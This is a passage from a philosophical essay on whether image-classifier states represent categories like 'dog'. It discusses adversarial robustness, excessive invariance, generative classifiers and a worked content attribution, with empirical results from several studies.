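Robust training weakens the first premise but doesn't eliminate it. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a CIFAR-10 network that correctly classified 93.68% of natural pictures and 73.71% of pictures attacked with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Small changes still overturned about a fifth of its correct answers. Robust training also weakens the second premise, because some of the changes that fool a robust network also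 change what people see.

Without these premises, the argument no longer shows that the network's state lacks the content "dog", but this doesn't establish that the state has that content. Suppose that every dog in the training photographs wore a red collar. A robust network could learn to output "dog" whenever it detected a red collar, since no change of 8/255 can remove one. The feature would be robust and easy to see, but there would be little reason to say that the state represents dogs.

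### Three readings of the change

Suppose engineers robustly retrain the classifier that labeled the altered cat image "dog", and it now labels the image "cat". We could describe this change in three ways.

It is hard to defend the view that robust training changes what the network's state represents from a proxy, the fine dog pattern, to the category, dogs. If the old state represented the pattern because it responded to the pattern, then by the same reasoning the new state represents the ears and muzzles it now responds to, and not dogs.

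Alternatively, the content was "dog" all along, and robust training changed only the cues the network uses. A birdwatcher who switches from tails to wingbeats to identify hawks is still identifying hawks. This reading follows if the history of the labels or the needs of a consumer fix the content, because robust training changes neither. It also makes robust training an improvement by a constant standard, but only if that standard includes accuracy on adversarial images, because robust networks usually make more mistakes than standard ones on natural photographs.

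Alternatively, the content may have been indeterminate after ordinary training, and robust training leaves fewer candidates. Ordinary training includes few pictures in which a dog or the dog pattern appears without the other, but robust training can supply many altered pictures of cats that contain the pattern and are labeled "cat". The candidates "dog pattern" and "dog or altered cat" then no longer fit what the network learned to do, while "dog", "thing that looks like a dog" and "picture that people label 'dog'" fit as well as before.

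This last reading commits us to the least and seems the best supported, unless the labels had already determined the content. It explains why robust training helps with the altered cat but would not help with the red collar.

### What the theories say about the robust network

Robust training selected against following the dog pattern whenever the attack added it to an image of a cat. If training can give a state a function, the function of the network's "dog" state is therefore not to indicate that pattern. But robust training did not select between dogs and other things that look like dogs in photographs, such as realistic stuffed dogs.

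How much information a network's dog state carries about dogs depends on which photographs are included. A robust network's dog state usually carries less than an ordinary network's across natural photographs, because the robust network is less accurate on them, but much more across adversarially altered ones. An informational theory therefore favours the robust network only if altered photographs are among the conditions that matter for content.

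Robust training doesn't give the network any way to detect its own errors, so the network has no more forward-looking content, in Buckner's sense, than it had before.

### Who decided which changes don't matter

The engineer who sets the perturbation budget decides which changes to an image are irrelevant. One could therefore object that the network has not discovered that fine patterns are irrelevant to whether an image shows a dog, because the engineer stipulated this.

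But people also stipulate the labels, and adults often teach children which differences matter. A standard that comes from a teacher can still govern what the learner does. The stipulation also covers only changes within the perturbation budget, while the interpretable gradients and the experiments of Gaziv and colleagues showed that the resemblance to human vision extends well beyond it.

If someone picks Gaziv and colleagues' network trained at length 3 because it affected people most, they have used human responses to choose the budget, so the network's fit with people is partly a result of that choice. This is a mild form of tuning, and it can't explain why robust networks affect people so much more than ordinary ones do.

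### Pixel distance and what people see

Even if an engineer may choose which changes to disregard, a limit on the size of the pixel change is a crude way to choose them. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) replaced the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, using a change of Euclidean length 19. Random noise of the same length is imperceptible, so a limit that allows the noise also allows the change from goldfinch to pineapple.

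For any picture, let ε* be the length of the smallest change that gives it a different correct label. If the largest change a network is trained to ignore is below ε*, the network may still react to larger changes that people disregard. If it is above ε*, the network is trained to mislabel some pictures, for example to classify some pineapples as goldfinches. Avoiding both problems would require a measure of distance that always puts pictures of the same class closer together than pictures of different classes. Such a measure would already solve the task, because a program given one labelled dog and one labelled cat could classify any other picture of a dog or cat by checking which of the two was closer. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that finding the right distance is as hard as classifying perfectly.

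Bartoldson and colleagues estimated how often attacks at the usual CIFAR-10 budget change a picture so much that its original label no longer fits. Their network got 2,629 of 10,000 attacked test pictures wrong. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, a multimodal model, then classified those pictures. A picture counted as valid if two of the four gave the original label, or if one of the people gave it with high confidence. By this standard, 727 pictures were invalid. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network.

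Benchmarks count these shared answers as errors, and so understate how well the network agrees with people. Bartoldson and colleagues put average human accuracy on all 10,000 attacked pictures at about 90%, assuming that people would correctly classify every one the network got right. Three raters from one team are too few for a precise figure. Even with this fairly lenient test of validity, 1,902 of the network's errors were on pictures whose original label still fitted, so the crude measure of distance explains only about a quarter of the failures.

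Bartoldson and colleagues also have preliminary evidence that attacks during training create invalid pictures. A network trained on these pictures learns, for example, to answer "cat" when people see a dog.

### Changes that robust networks wrongly ignore

Tramèr and colleagues tested for excessive invariance, which metamers can also reveal. They made small changes to images that altered what people saw but left the network's classification unchanged. They used handwritten digits because these were the only images for which training had produced robustness to large changes.

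To alter an 8, for example, their program searched the dataset for the digit of another class that was closest to it after small rotations and shifts. It then changed the 8 to bring it closer to that digit, within the budget. The program produced 100 altered digits for each kind of budget, and one researcher made 50 by hand in an image editor. Forty people each classified 100 digits, half of them unaltered. An alteration succeeded if at least 70% of the people who saw the digit agreed on a new label.

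With changes of up to 0.4 per pixel, 37% of the program's alterations and 88% of the handmade ones succeeded. At 0.3, the figures were 21% and 26%. Tramèr and colleagues then checked how often networks gave the program's successful alterations the same new label that humans did. The ABS defence, in the last column, classifies a digit by how well a separate model of each class can reproduce it.

| Allowed change | Ordinary network | Robust training, budget 0.3 | ABS |
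|---|---|---|---|
| A few pixels (typically 25), by any amount | 80% | 56% | 58% |
| Every pixel, by up to 0.3 | 33% | 0% | 14% |
| Every pixel, by up to 0.4 | 51% | 16% | 18% |

Only the middle row is within the robust network's training budget, and it is based on about 21 digits. But the direction is the same in all three rows. In a further series of networks, those trained with larger budgets agreed with people less often, and even those trained with budgets below 0.1 agreed less often than an ordinary network.

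A network with a mathematical guarantee did no better. Its designers had proved that it would keep at least 87% accuracy on the test labels if no pixel changed by more than 0.4. Its labels matched people's on 63% of all the program's alterations within that limit (60% according to the paper's introduction) and on 12% of the handmade ones. The proof is correct, but it concerns accuracy on the original labels, which people no longer gave to many of the altered digits.

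Tramèr and colleagues explain this with overly robust features, which predict the label in the training data and survive large changes but do not make the object what it is. In a simplified version of their example, each input contains two numbers. The first is 0.5 or −0.5, and its sign is the correct class. The second is 1 or −1, and its sign matches the class 95% of the time in a tidied-up dataset but only 50.5% of the time elsewhere. An attacker who can shift each number by 0.99 can reverse the sign of the first but not the second. Robust training on the tidied-up dataset therefore favours the second number, which barely predicts the class outside that dataset. The red collar works the same way, so a feature's robustness is no evidence that it is part of what makes an object a member of its category.

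Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, tried to train against both kinds of error. Ordinary robust training lowered a network's accuracy on handmade invariance-based digits from 80.0% to 57.9%. A network trained on ordinary adversarial examples and 500 invariance-based ones that ten people had labelled reached 71.0% on the invariance-based digits and 79.0% on the ordinary adversarial examples. The conflict is therefore less severe than robust training alone suggests, though 71.0% is still below the ordinary network's 80.0%. Rauter and colleagues also found that the labels from Tramèr and colleagues' program were often wrong and harmed training. This doesn't affect Tramèr and colleagues' results above, which used people's labels.

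Excessive invariance limits the range of pictures in which a dog state is reliable. It doesn't show that the state has no content, since a state that means "dog" can persist after someone turns the dog into a cat. The limit may be less severe for photographs, because a budget of 4/255 is about a twentieth of 0.3, and most dogs in photographs are too large to erase with it. But Tramèr and colleagues warn that networks trained on small photographs with a budget of 32/255 may already be too invariant, and that any dataset with small objects will have the problem at some budget.

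### Classifiers that model what a dog looks like

Robust training is one way to make a classifier rely on features that people use. Another is to classify with a generative model, which learns to produce pictures. If all classes are equally likely beforehand, the most probable class for a picture x is the class y under which x is most probable, and a generative model can estimate the probability of x under each class.

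Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, did this with three text-to-image models. Two of them, Imagen and Stable Diffusion, are diffusion models. To classify a picture, the researchers added noise to it and had the model remove the noise once for each class, guided by a caption such as "A bad photo of a dog". They repeated this at different noise levels t and chose the class with the smallest value of

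E[wₜ · ‖x − x̂(xₜ, y, t)‖²],

where xₜ is the noisy picture, x̂ is the reconstruction for class y, and wₜ is the weight of each noise level. The third model, Parti, calculates the probability of the picture directly.

Jaini and colleagues compared the models with 90 people on 17 sets of distorted or unusual pictures. One set mixed shapes and textures, like the cat with elephant skin. Shape bias is the share of answers that followed the shape, among those that followed either shape or texture.

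The generative models did very well, but being generative may not be the reason. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) noticed in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* that Imagen had received its pictures at only 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine detail. They gave shrunken or blurred pictures to OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP that, unlike Imagen, does not generate pictures.

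| Classifier | Shape bias | Accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96% | 72% | 0.43 |
| Imagen | 99% | 71% | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion | 93% | 69% | 0.26 |
| Parti | 92% | 58% | 0.23 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 21% | 56% | 0.21 |
| OpenCLIP | 60% | 78% | 0.28 |
| OpenCLIP, pictures shrunk to 64 by 64 | 91% | 75% | 0.35 |
| OpenCLIP, blurred pictures | 96% | 72% | 0.37 |

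Blurring made OpenCLIP's pattern of errors more humanlike than Imagen's. Wolff and colleagues suggest that the blur roughly matches what people's vision loses when they see a picture for only 200 milliseconds, as in these experiments.

The blur left OpenCLIP's parameters unchanged, so if training history fixes the content of the network's states, those states represent the same things with and without the blur. In that case, shape bias and error consistency can change a great deal while the content stays the same. Shape bias is also easy to raise without improving the network. When Jaini and colleagues trained and tested a ResNet-50 with added noise, its shape bias rose from 21% to 78%, but its accuracy fell to 43% and its error consistency to 0.18.

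To isolate the effect of generative training, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, trained networks of one design both to assign labels and to estimate how probable a picture is, varying only the balance between the two. In each of six comparisons with people, some mixture did better than either extreme. The best mixtures reached a shape bias of nearly 70%. Nine of the 11 settings were mixtures, so a mixture would come first in all six comparisons about 30% of the time by chance. However, the scores form a fairly consistent pattern, with most of the best settings near an even balance, so generative training probably contributes something.

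Generative classifiers have their own shortcuts. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) reports advantages for them on realistic tests in which the pictures differ from the training data, though they need an impractical amount of computation. But *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) finds that diffusion classifiers depend on the background considerably more than OpenCLIP does. If a lawn makes the reconstruction for "dog" fit better, the classifier's answer depends partly on the lawn. The ABS defence, which also models how each class looks, gave the same answer after many changes that turned one digit into another. If a classifier models what dogs look like, that is a reason to attribute the content "thing that looks like a dog" to it, but it needs the same tests as a robust network.

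### A worked attribution for "dog"

The ResNet-50 that Gaziv and colleagues trained against changes of length 3 is a good example because they tested its effect on people, who chose among nine kinds of animal. A change of length 3 can alter a square about six pixels wide by 0.3 per value in a picture 224 pixels wide. This could erase a very distant dog but could hardly turn a large one into a cat, so the training labels should nearly always have stayed correct.

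If training or labels can give a state its content, we can say that this network's dog state represents something that looks like a dog. This content is more than "dog pattern" but less than "dog" in the sense that excludes a perfect stuffed dog. How well the evidence supports this attribution depends on the pictures.

| Claim about the dog state | Evidence | Range of pictures |
|---|---|---|
| It is in error when a slightly altered cat causes it | Training kept the label "cat" on such pictures | Photographs of the nine kinds of animal, changed by up to length 3 |
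| It responds to features that make people see a dog | People chose the intended category 60% of the time when the network guided the changes | Photographs changed by up to length 30 using this network |
| It has the same boundary as the human category | None, and results from other robust networks count against it | None |

The 60% is an average over all nine target categories, so the figure for dogs could be higher or lower. Another experiment makes it less likely that the result depends on the labels. Gaziv and colleagues steered pictures towards new kinds of animal, using only the network's average activations for 60 photographs of each. People still often chose the intended animal, though less often than before.

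The attribution doesn't extend to noise or to synthetic pictures that lie between two categories. On such pictures, the robust networks that Reznik and colleagues targeted agreed with people only at chance. This ResNet-50 was not among them, so its boundary could be closer to ours, but that can't be assumed.

For image changes of length 3 to 30, the evidence shows that changes which strengthen the network's dog state often make people see a dog, but not that the state disappears when people stop seeing one. Experimenters could test whether it does by editing photographs of dogs by hand until people see cats, as Tramèr and colleagues did with digits, and checking whether the network still classifies them as dogs.
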